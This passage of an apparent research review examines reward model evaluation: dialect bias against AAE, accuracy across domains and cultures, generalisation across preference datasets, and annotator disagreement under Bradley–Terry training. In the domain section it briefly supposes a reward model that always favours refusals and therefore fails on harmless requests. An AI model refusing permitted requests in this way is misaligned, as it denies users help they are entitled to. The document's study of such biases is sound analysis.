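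The human-written texts were 2,019 tweets and 346 passages from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), which found suitable text by searching for patterns such as "ain't" and double negatives. Apart from naturalness, these texts also differ from RewardBench because most are social media posts rather than assistant answers, and because the models scored them without a prompt, which is unlike anything in the models' training.

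The direction of translation also differs. The RewardBench texts were adapted from mainstream English into AAE, while the tweets were adapted from AAE into mainstream English. If adapting a text makes it slightly awkward, this would count against AAE in the first comparison and against mainstream English in the second. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dialect, so the consistent penalty on RewardBench could come largely from the rewriting.

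### Replies to prompts in dialect

All 17 models favoured mainstream replies even when the prompt was in AAE. This result has the same weakness, because the AAE replies came from the same rewriting rules. The dialect of the prompt made little difference (d averaged 0.57 for AAE prompts and 0.62 for mainstream ones). The models seem mostly to have penalised the rewritten replies, whatever the prompt's dialect.

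Classifiers and implicit models differed slightly. All 12 classifiers favoured the mainstream reply less strongly after an AAE prompt. Of the five implicit models, one did so, two showed no change, and two favoured it slightly more strongly.

Kou and colleagues studied this effect directly in implicit rewards. For ten families of open models, they calculated how much DPO had raised or lowered the probability of two replies that differed only in dialect features, per token. With $x_d$ and $y_d$ for a prompt and reply in the dialect, and $x_s$ and $y_s$ for the standard versions, their measure is

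$$\big[r(x_d,y_d) - r(x_d,y_s)\big] - \big[r(x_s,y_d) - r(x_s,y_s)\big].$$

The measure is positive if a dialect prompt raises the reward for the dialect reply relative to the standard one. Any general penalty on dialect replies, including one for awkward wording, cancels out if it is the same for both prompts.

For AAE, the measure was negative in nine of the ten families, so DPO favoured an AAE reply even less when the user wrote in AAE. For British and Australian spelling, it was not clearly negative in nine of the ten. After adjustment for reply length and how probable the replies already were, DPO in all ten families favoured matching those spellings over matching AAE and Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore). One family showed the opposite before adjustment. The differences are small, around 0.01 to 0.05 in log-probability per token.

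A reward model can be right to favour a reply in mainstream English. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety they would want an AI system to use in seven situations. Most answers were either mainstream English or an option to switch between mainstream English and AAE. Participants preferred mainstream English for email but were more open to the system automatically matching the user's variety in text messages. A reward model that never favoured AAE replies, or always favoured replies that matched the prompt's variety, would therefore go against some of these participants' preferences.

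### Changing only the prompt

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,200 reasoning problems, each in both standard English and AAE. The two versions of each problem had the same correct answer and differed only in wording.

Eight of the ten models scored the same answer significantly differently depending on whether the prompt was in standard English or AAE. Five gave it a higher score after the standard English prompt, and three after the AAE prompt. On average, answers to programming problems scored 0.43 points higher with standard English prompts, while answers to logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher with AAE prompts. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All four effects were small (|d| ≤ 0.25).

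These differences are hard to interpret because the scores are for different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training does not make scores comparable between prompts. The experiment had only the right answer to each problem, so it could not measure accuracy, which also requires a wrong answer.

Elle also had the models score single words or pieces of words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless" (d = 0.27), so the models do not penalise dialect vocabulary in every context. But the two lists also differ in meaning and formality, and "Calculate" would be an odd answer to the question in any dialect.

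The two studies support a narrower claim than a general bias against AAE. Writing the prompt in AAE has a small effect that varies in direction by model and task, but using rules to convert the response into AAE consistently lowers its score. The evidence for lower pair accuracy comes only from Mire and colleagues' rewritten pairs. Testing it properly would require pairs that AAE speakers wrote and labelled themselves, which Mire and colleagues recommend as future work.

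### LLM judges and other dialects

Neither study tested reward models that write out their judgments, but the language models they are built on are also less accurate on AAE. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of Elle's problems in standard English and 88.0% in AAE. In a separate comparison of nine smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while translating the problems or adding random typing errors lowered it by at most 1.2. Unfamiliar spelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss.

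*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models tended to rate tweets in African American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones. The bias was stronger when a model was given both versions of a tweet together. LLM judges often compare responses side by side too, although rating traits is a different task from rating the quality of an answer.

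There is even less evidence on reward models for dialects of other languages. Everyday spoken Arabic differs from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, but M-RewardBench has only one Arabic version. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) found that language models can understand and write Arabic dialects reasonably well but tend to answer in Modern Standard Arabic, and that post-training can strengthen this tendency. A reward model that favours the standard variety could contribute to this tendency, but the study did not test reward models.

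*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) provides the closest available measurement. It compares LLM judges' scores with human scores for Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic, and counts a judge as accurate if its score is within one point of the human score on a five-step scale. This is much more lenient than pair accuracy, since a judge that always gave the middle score would be counted wrong only when people gave the highest or lowest score.

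*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), another Arabic study, tests whether pretrained language models prefer certain varieties of Egyptian Arabic, and it uses a control that would also help with AAE. The control is a set of sentences whose future-tense marker has been replaced with a letter that marks no tense in any Arabic dialect. A model that does not prefer the real dialect to these broken sentences is treating the dialect as bad grammar. Adding responses to the AAE test that are altered as much as the AAE ones, but are ungrammatical, would show how much of the 4-point drop comes from the dialect and how much from any departure from standard English.

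## Accuracy across task domains and cultural subjects

A reward model can pick the right response on nearly every item in one task domain and on fewer than half in another. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from user prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. It has six domains, five of which are in the table. Each item has four responses, so guessing scores 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B are classifiers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an LLM judge. The Skywork model had the highest average in the study.

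| Domain | What the correct response does | How the researchers set the label | Skywork | Gemini | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Answers the question asked | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Safety | Refuses or helps as the policy requires | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7% | 88.1% | 95.8% |
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% | 75.5% | 78.5% |
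| Mathematics | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6% | 89.8% | 70.0% |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checks the rule | 66.3% | 61.9% | 37.2% |

The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. All three models score between 81 and 83 on Ties.

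QRM's best and worst domains are almost 59 points apart, Skywork's 32 and Gemini's 28. The hardest domains also differ between models. Mathematics is Gemini's best domain but the second worst for both classifiers.

RewardBench 2 has no coding domain, but the original RewardBench does. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a small LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on RewardBench pairs. The judge was right on 86.8% of code pairs, 86.6% of mathematics pairs and 71.9% of safety pairs.

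### What makes a domain hard

Answers to mathematics, code and precise-instruction tasks can be checked, so the labels are nearly certain and a perfect reward model could approach 100% accuracy. But the reward model has to check the answers itself. A short program can find every "u" in a response, while a language model processes text in chunks that usually span several letters, which may be one reason accuracy on precise instructions is so low.

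In mathematics, the underlying language model mattered most. Malik and colleagues' reward models trained from a 7B version of Qwen 2.5 beat those trained from 70B Llama models. In other domains, the choice of preference data made more difference. The Skywork dataset helped most with focus and safety, and the Tülu dataset helped most with factuality.

Safety labels depend on a policy about when to refuse. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid cases where users might disagree about that policy, which probably makes their safety items easier. A judge with a more permissive policy than the one behind the labels can lose points even if it understands every response.

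An average safety score can also hide a bias towards refusing or complying. RM-Bench, another English benchmark, has 284 harmful requests that should be refused and 157 harmless ones that sound alarming, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A model that always favoured refusals would be right on 64% of these prompts but wrong on every harmless one.

People judge creative writing and open conversation largely by taste, and tastes differ. Malik and colleagues preferred labels they could verify for RewardBench 2, so a high average score on it is not evidence that a model can predict taste.

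Accuracy also depends on how researchers produce the wrong responses. The wrong responses in Focus answer a slightly different question, and most classifiers detect this mismatch easily. In Factuality, the researchers kept a label only when two language models agreed on it. This removes the responses that are hardest for language models to judge, so reward models may miss more factual errors in ordinary use than they do on this test.

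### Training in one domain and testing in another

Su and colleagues trained their 7B judge on mathematics, then on mathematics and code, and then on all three domains, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench each time.

| Training domains | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
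| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by almost 5 points and lowered accuracy on safety by 3, though the drop could be due to chance because RewardBench has only about 740 safety pairs. Adding safety data raised safety accuracy by 14 points and lowered mathematics accuracy by a little over 1 point. The final judge was still more accurate than the untrained one in all three domains.

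Su and colleagues explain the losses through the gradients, which give the direction in which each domain's loss rises fastest. If $g_d$ is the gradient for domain $d$, $\lambda_d$ the domain's weight in training and $\eta$ the step size, one training step changes the loss in domain $e$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \lambda_d\, g_e \cdot g_d\Big].$$

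The first term always lowers the loss. The second term raises it when the gradients of two domains point in opposing directions, and if it outweighs the first, the model gets worse at domain $e$ while improving overall. To avoid this, Su and colleagues trained a specialist model for each of three domains and then trained a single model to imitate them. This raised average scores across eight benchmarks by about 5% relative to mixed training.

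Accuracy can drop sharply even between two datasets that are both meant to measure helpfulness. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) studies this drop in weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels the data for a larger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

One study used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. For each one, it trained a small teacher model on half of the training pairs with their original labels, then used the teacher to relabel the other half for training a larger student. It tested the student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind. The study ran this experiment with a Llama teacher and student of 1B and 8B parameters, and with a Qwen pair of 1.7B and 8B. For comparison, it also trained the large models on original labels.

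The table shows the large Llama model trained on original labels, so errors by a weak teacher play no part in these drops.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 is almost 12 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. The student trained on the weak teacher's labels for HelpSteer3 reached 75.7% accuracy on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, which is close to chance.

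Le and colleagues separated the effect of changing datasets from the effect of weak labels. Let $A(\text{gold}_S, T)$ be the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a large model trained on the original labels of dataset $S$, and $A(\text{weak}_S, T)$ the accuracy of a student trained on weak labels. Then

$$A(\text{gold}_T,T) - A(\text{weak}_S,T) = \underbrace{A(\text{gold}_T,T) - A(\text{gold}_S,T)}_{5.22} + \underbrace{A(\text{gold}_S,T) - A(\text{weak}_S,T)}_{1.15}.$$

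With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the total gap averaged 6.37 percentage points over all tests on a different dataset, and more than four fifths of it remained with the original labels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gap was only 1.01 points, so the usual test would have missed most of the problem.

Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its hidden states move away from those of the original language model. It reduced the part of the gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 but did little to reduce the other 5.22 points.

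Another method, SEAM, has the untrained large model write reasons based on general principles before the small model picks a label. A Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, 9 points higher than the same model trained on the original labels, but it scored 15 points lower than that model on HelpSteer3 itself. Some of what a model learns from the original HelpSteer3 labels therefore seems to be specific to that dataset.

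The datasets differ in text, response length and labelling standard. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences, so it isn't clear which causes most of the loss in accuracy.

### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace accuracy on new data to two properties, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between two responses' scores, $\Delta_r = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. If the true margin is 2 points and the model's estimate of it is off by less than 2, the model still ranks the responses correctly. A larger margin thus leaves room for a larger error.

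Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter in the test. For two possible score functions $f$ and $g$, it is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}.$$

The numerator is how much the two functions disagree about margins in the training comparisons, and the denominator is how much they disagree about test responses to the same prompt. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two functions can fit the training data almost equally well and still rank the test responses differently. More precisely, for any $k > 0$, accuracy is with high probability at least

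$$\Pr\big(|\Delta^{*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda},$$

where $\Delta^{*}$ is the true margin and $C$ is larger for more flexible models and smaller with more training data. In experiments with artificial data, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

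| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, which could explain their low connectivity, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. SHP has better connectivity and gives higher accuracy despite smaller margins. UltraFeedback has the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, and it gives the best accuracy.

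The results fit the theory, but four datasets are a weak test of an explanation with two variables. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and still gives slightly higher accuracy. The experiment also could measure only the margins of the learned score, while the theory is about those of the true score.

A more basic limit is that the theory assumes the same true score in training and testing. It covers a change in which responses people compare, such as from short answers to long ones, but if the test annotators prefer different things from the training annotators, better connectivity can't correct the resulting error.

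### The same content in different styles

Users who ask about the same subject may want very different answers, and a reward model has to infer from the prompt which one is better. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this on 1,097 prompts from chat, writing, reasoning and safety datasets. Language models wrote four responses to each prompt, which are meant to be equally correct but differ stylistically in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.

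A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, it matched the terse, formal response with a request for a definition to use in legal documents, and the long, casual response with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt, checked mathematics and code automatically, and used other language models to check quality and consistency of meaning. They also inspected a random 20% of the items themselves.

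This design controls for preferences that ignore the prompt, because every response is the right choice for its own prompts and a wrong choice for the others. A reward model that always preferred formal answers, for example, would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time. RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier, scored 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on best of four.

The table shows three of the 24 models and scoring methods in the study. The last column is the share of items on which the model ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings of a prompt.

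| Model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | All pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (classifier) | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B (ranks all four together) | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (judges each response as good or not) | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

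The best results, from different models, were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choosing among four responses. Most of the difference arises because the right response has to beat three others instead of one. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a model that ranked 70% of pairs correctly would put the right response first among four about 47% of the time. Zhou and Li, however, treat choosing among four as a separate weakness.

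The wording alone may not explain Qwen3-235B's low consistency. Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before each ranking, so some changes could come from the order of the responses. Ties also complicate the results, because the study counts them as errors. Judges that gave each response a whole number from 1 to 10 scored as low as 30% on pairs, well below guessing.

Zhou and Li conclude that reasoning is difficult for all models because mathematics and code leave less room for differences in style. The classifiers' results fit this conclusion, but Qwen3-235B was 5 points more accurate on reasoning than on writing.

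Models that score high on other benchmarks can score much lower on RMGAP. *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for code, reports 94.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on RewardBench and 76.9% on RewardBench 2. Roughly half of that drop could come from choosing among four responses instead of two. The number of responses cannot explain the drop from 94.8% to 70.0% on RMGAP, because both figures are for pairs. Most RewardBench pairs set a better response against a worse one, so a model can get many of them right by judging general quality. A score of 95% on RewardBench is therefore little evidence that a model can adapt to what different users want.

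RM-Bench tests almost the opposite skill from RMGAP. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that RM-Bench's wrong responses may look more polished than the correct ones, so a model has to put substance before style. Training a model to ignore style could therefore improve its RM-Bench score but make it worse at RMGAP. A good reward model would put correctness first and then consider the style the user asked for.

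Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses, and none of the preferences came from real users. Zhou and Li don't report how often people pick the intended response, so the highest realistic score could be well below 100%.

### Cultural knowledge as a domain

A response can be fluent, polite and wrong about the culture it describes. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, an ICLR 2026 paper, introduced the CARB benchmark to test whether reward models notice. CARB has 8,576 items covering ten cultures, each represented by one language, and four subjects:

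- Everyday cultural knowledge, with questions that GPT-4o wrote from cultural reference sources.
- Values, with questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.
- Safety, with prompts from multilingual datasets of toxic language.
- Language, with idioms and their meanings in context.

The researchers produced correct responses by giving strong language models the question and reference material about the right culture. They produced the three incorrect responses by supplying material about the wrong culture instead. Three annotators checked 200 items per culture, with agreement above 80%.

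The table gives accuracy for the best LLM judge and the best classifier, along with an average calculated from the published scores of the ten best models. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Language of the culture | Qwen3-235B (judge) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | Average of the ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
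| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 67.5% |

The study reports higher accuracy in languages with more data, but English and Spanish are in the bottom three among the ten best models. The low English average comes from the LLM judges, which average 69.6% in English, compared with 76.1% for the three classifiers. The researchers attribute the judges' low average to the English language items, where the judges often failed to distinguish between several good responses.

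CARB uses different questions for each culture, so the German questions may be easier than the Arabic ones, and the table can't show that models understand German culture better. Comparing models on the same culture's questions is safer.

Models did best on safety and worst on values, where results also varied most between cultures. Values are difficult because the benchmark gives each culture one correct answer, even though people within a culture often disagree.

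Training a judge model on other subjects can make it less accurate on cultural ones. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.6%, while RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, a version trained to reason about preferences, scored 54.6%. The two scored within a point of each other on M-RewardBench. The researchers attribute the lower score to RM-R1's training data, which is mostly mathematics and code.

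Retraining RM-R1 on the paper's data mix, which includes cultural examples, raised its accuracy to 75.5%. The paper's own training method, which has the judge write out cultural criteria before deciding, reached 78.8% from the same Qwen model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the data.

### Surface features and cultural alignment

Because the incorrect responses draw on the wrong culture, a reward model could do well on CARB by checking which country a response names. To test for such shortcuts, the researchers altered 100 responses each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and measured how much the scores changed. One alteration replaced the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. The other three removed the name, translated the response or rephrased it.

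The best models reacted most to the changed fact, while the weaker ones (four of the five classifiers and three of the five judges) reacted more to the surface changes. The results therefore show reliance on surface features mainly in models that score low, although the paper's abstract describes it as a general problem. Translation can also be a fair reason for a lower score.

A reward model's CARB score predicted how useful it was for cultural tasks. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same Llama-based language model with reinforcement learning, then tested the trained models on regional knowledge and culturally specific questions. CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in the test results ($r^2 > 0.6$), while M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10%. CARB accuracy also correlated more strongly with results in best-of-N sampling with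 20 reward models. GPT-4o helped to write CARB and graded the open-ended answers, so the way GPT-4o represents these cultures may account for part of the agreement.

Malik and colleagues found a similar match between subjects in best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. Accuracy on their mathematics domain was an especially good predictor of results on mathematics and coding tasks, and the overall average correlated at 0.87 with average results. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some higher-scoring reward models did much worse, especially those built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the language model they were used to train.

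## Why one reward model cannot match groups that disagree

Suppose group A supplies 70% of the labels in a dataset and group B supplies 30%. The members of each group agree among themselves, but the two groups choose different responses on 40% of the pairs. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can match only one group on each of these pairs. The table shows three possible models, all of which match both groups on the remaining 60%.

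| Choice on conflicting pairs | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average over labels | Both groups equal | Accuracy on majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A's | 100% | 60% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| A's on half, B's on half | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always B's | 60% | 100% | 72% | 80% | 60% |

The first model has the highest average over labels. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This model scores 100% on those labels, so the report does not show B's losses.

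Averaging the two groups' accuracies with equal weight doesn't reveal the losses either, because a model can agree with only one group on each conflicting pair. If the groups conflict on a share $c$ of the pairs, their accuracies can sum to at most $2-c$, or 160% here. Only separate accuracies for A and B show how that total is split between them.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Groups need not be unanimous for this limit to apply. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who choose the first response in pair $i$. A model that scores the first response higher matches a share $p_i$ of the labels, and one that scores the second higher matches $1-p_i$. A tie earns half a point, which is never better than siding with the majority. Over $n$ pairs, the highest possible accuracy is therefore

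$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

In the example this is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$. A larger model or more training data cannot raise it, but giving the model information about who is choosing can. Personalised reward models are based on this idea.

This formula overstates the ceiling when each pair has few annotators. With one label per pair, it always gives 100%. If 70% of all annotators would prefer one response, a sample of three will all agree 37% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the larger share averages 79%.

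Corrections for this bias can give very different results. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines GoEmotions, a dataset for recognising emotions in text. By one estimate, 39% of a model's errors were unavoidable, and by another, all of them were.

### What training on pooled labels produces

A pooled reward model learns from all annotators' choices together, with no record of who made which. If a share $q$ of them choose the first response in a pair, the average Bradley–Terry loss for a score gap $\Delta$ is

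$$-q\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-q$, so the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a conflicting pair in the example, that is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

If the annotators do not split into groups on a pair, but each one chooses the first response 70% of the time, the labels have the same 70:30 split and the fitted gap is again 0.85. The score therefore does not show whether the population is divided or shares the same uncertainty.

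Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Everyone would repeat their choice on the divided pair, but each person would repeat theirs on the uncertain pair only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time.

A modest gap in scores can also become a near-certain choice when developers use the model. Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the higher score however small its lead. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original language model, and its ideal result makes each response's probability proportional to

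$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the original model was equally likely to give either response, a reward gap of 0.85 with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the annotators' 70:30 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio becomes $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so group B almost never gets the response it prefers.

### How reward models score contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how real reward models treat disagreement, using individual annotations from two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5.

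A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless every annotator had declared a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. The annotators were not sorted into groups, so these figures measure disagreement between individuals.

They then read samples of contested pairs and assigned each one or more of ten causes.

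| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the AI system says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
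| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Next, they trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on majority labels or on every annotator's label separately, and tested them on new pairs. The figures below are the Bradley–Terry probability of the response the model scored higher. They measure the model's confidence in its choice, whether or not that choice was correct. A probability of 0.5 would mean equal scores. In "strongly contested" pairs, some annotators called one response significantly better and others called the other response significantly better.

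| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models scored the two responses about as far apart on contested pairs as on agreed ones. This is expected with majority labels, which record a three-to-one vote as a plain win, but a model trained on all labels should in theory give contested pairs a smaller gap. On MultiPref, using all labels lowered the probabilities by a similar amount for both kinds of pair, so the model had become less confident overall without learning which pairs would divide people. The formula for the ideal gap assumes that the model can fit each pair's vote, and these pairs were not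 in its training data.

The way the two sets are defined may explain part of the result. The contested set leaves out pairs with only slight preferences, while the agreed set may include them. The two responses in a contested pair could therefore differ more from each other, which would widen the gap in scores.

LLM judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When annotators disagreed about whether the AI system should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that refuses whenever some users would want a refusal will therefore score lower with this judge.

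### Whether the disagreement is mostly error

A reward model that matches the majority vote serves everyone if contested labels are mostly mistakes, because the vote removes them. But if annotators disagree because their preferences differ, the vote also removes the minority's preferences.

Some of the best evidence that disagreement can come from error is in summarisation. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review an earlier dataset in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing them, they agreed on about 95%. People with settled differences in taste would not normally agree this often after talking, although some may have given way to colleagues. The researchers also shared a task and a professional background, unlike the users of a chatbot.

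Individuals are inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI systems should use stored information about a user, had ten people repeat comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%), almost exactly the rate expected if they had a 70% chance of choosing their favored response each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators in two datasets often gave very similar items scores at least 15 points apart, though small differences between the items could justify some of those gaps.

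Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreement in their data comes from individual preferences. They found that errors contributed to disagreement in only 14% of contested MultiPref pairs and 24% of contested HelpSteer2 pairs. Length, technical level, unclear prompts and similar factors influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs, since the annotators did not explain their choices. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 pairs, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. Disagreement over two answers of different lengths also doesn't prove that the annotators' tastes differ. Four people who are each unsure whether the longer answer is better can split two against two, and would be just as likely to split differently the next day.

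The strongly contested pairs are harder to explain as indifference. They make up 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2. An annotator might call a response much better because they missed an error, but errors are too rare in the sample to account for most contested pairs.

Each explanation is probably right for different data. Readers may all be unsure which of two summaries of similar quality is better, but when they compare a refusal with a full answer, they can each be certain and still disagree. Neither dataset includes repeated choices by the same annotators, so the share of contested pairs that comes from stable differences between people is unknown for both.

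Discarding pairs that annotators disagree on is risky even where error is common. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set with a range of agreement levels produced a more accurate model than the set with the highest agreement. This may be because the pairs people find easiest teach a model only obvious differences.

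### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity, random mistakes or different labelling instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others.

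The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest. There, for each response $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually has. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. A small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite, does not change the order.

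One of their examples has three responses. The numbers show how much each part of the population values them.

| Share of people | Response $a$ | Response $b$ | Response $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

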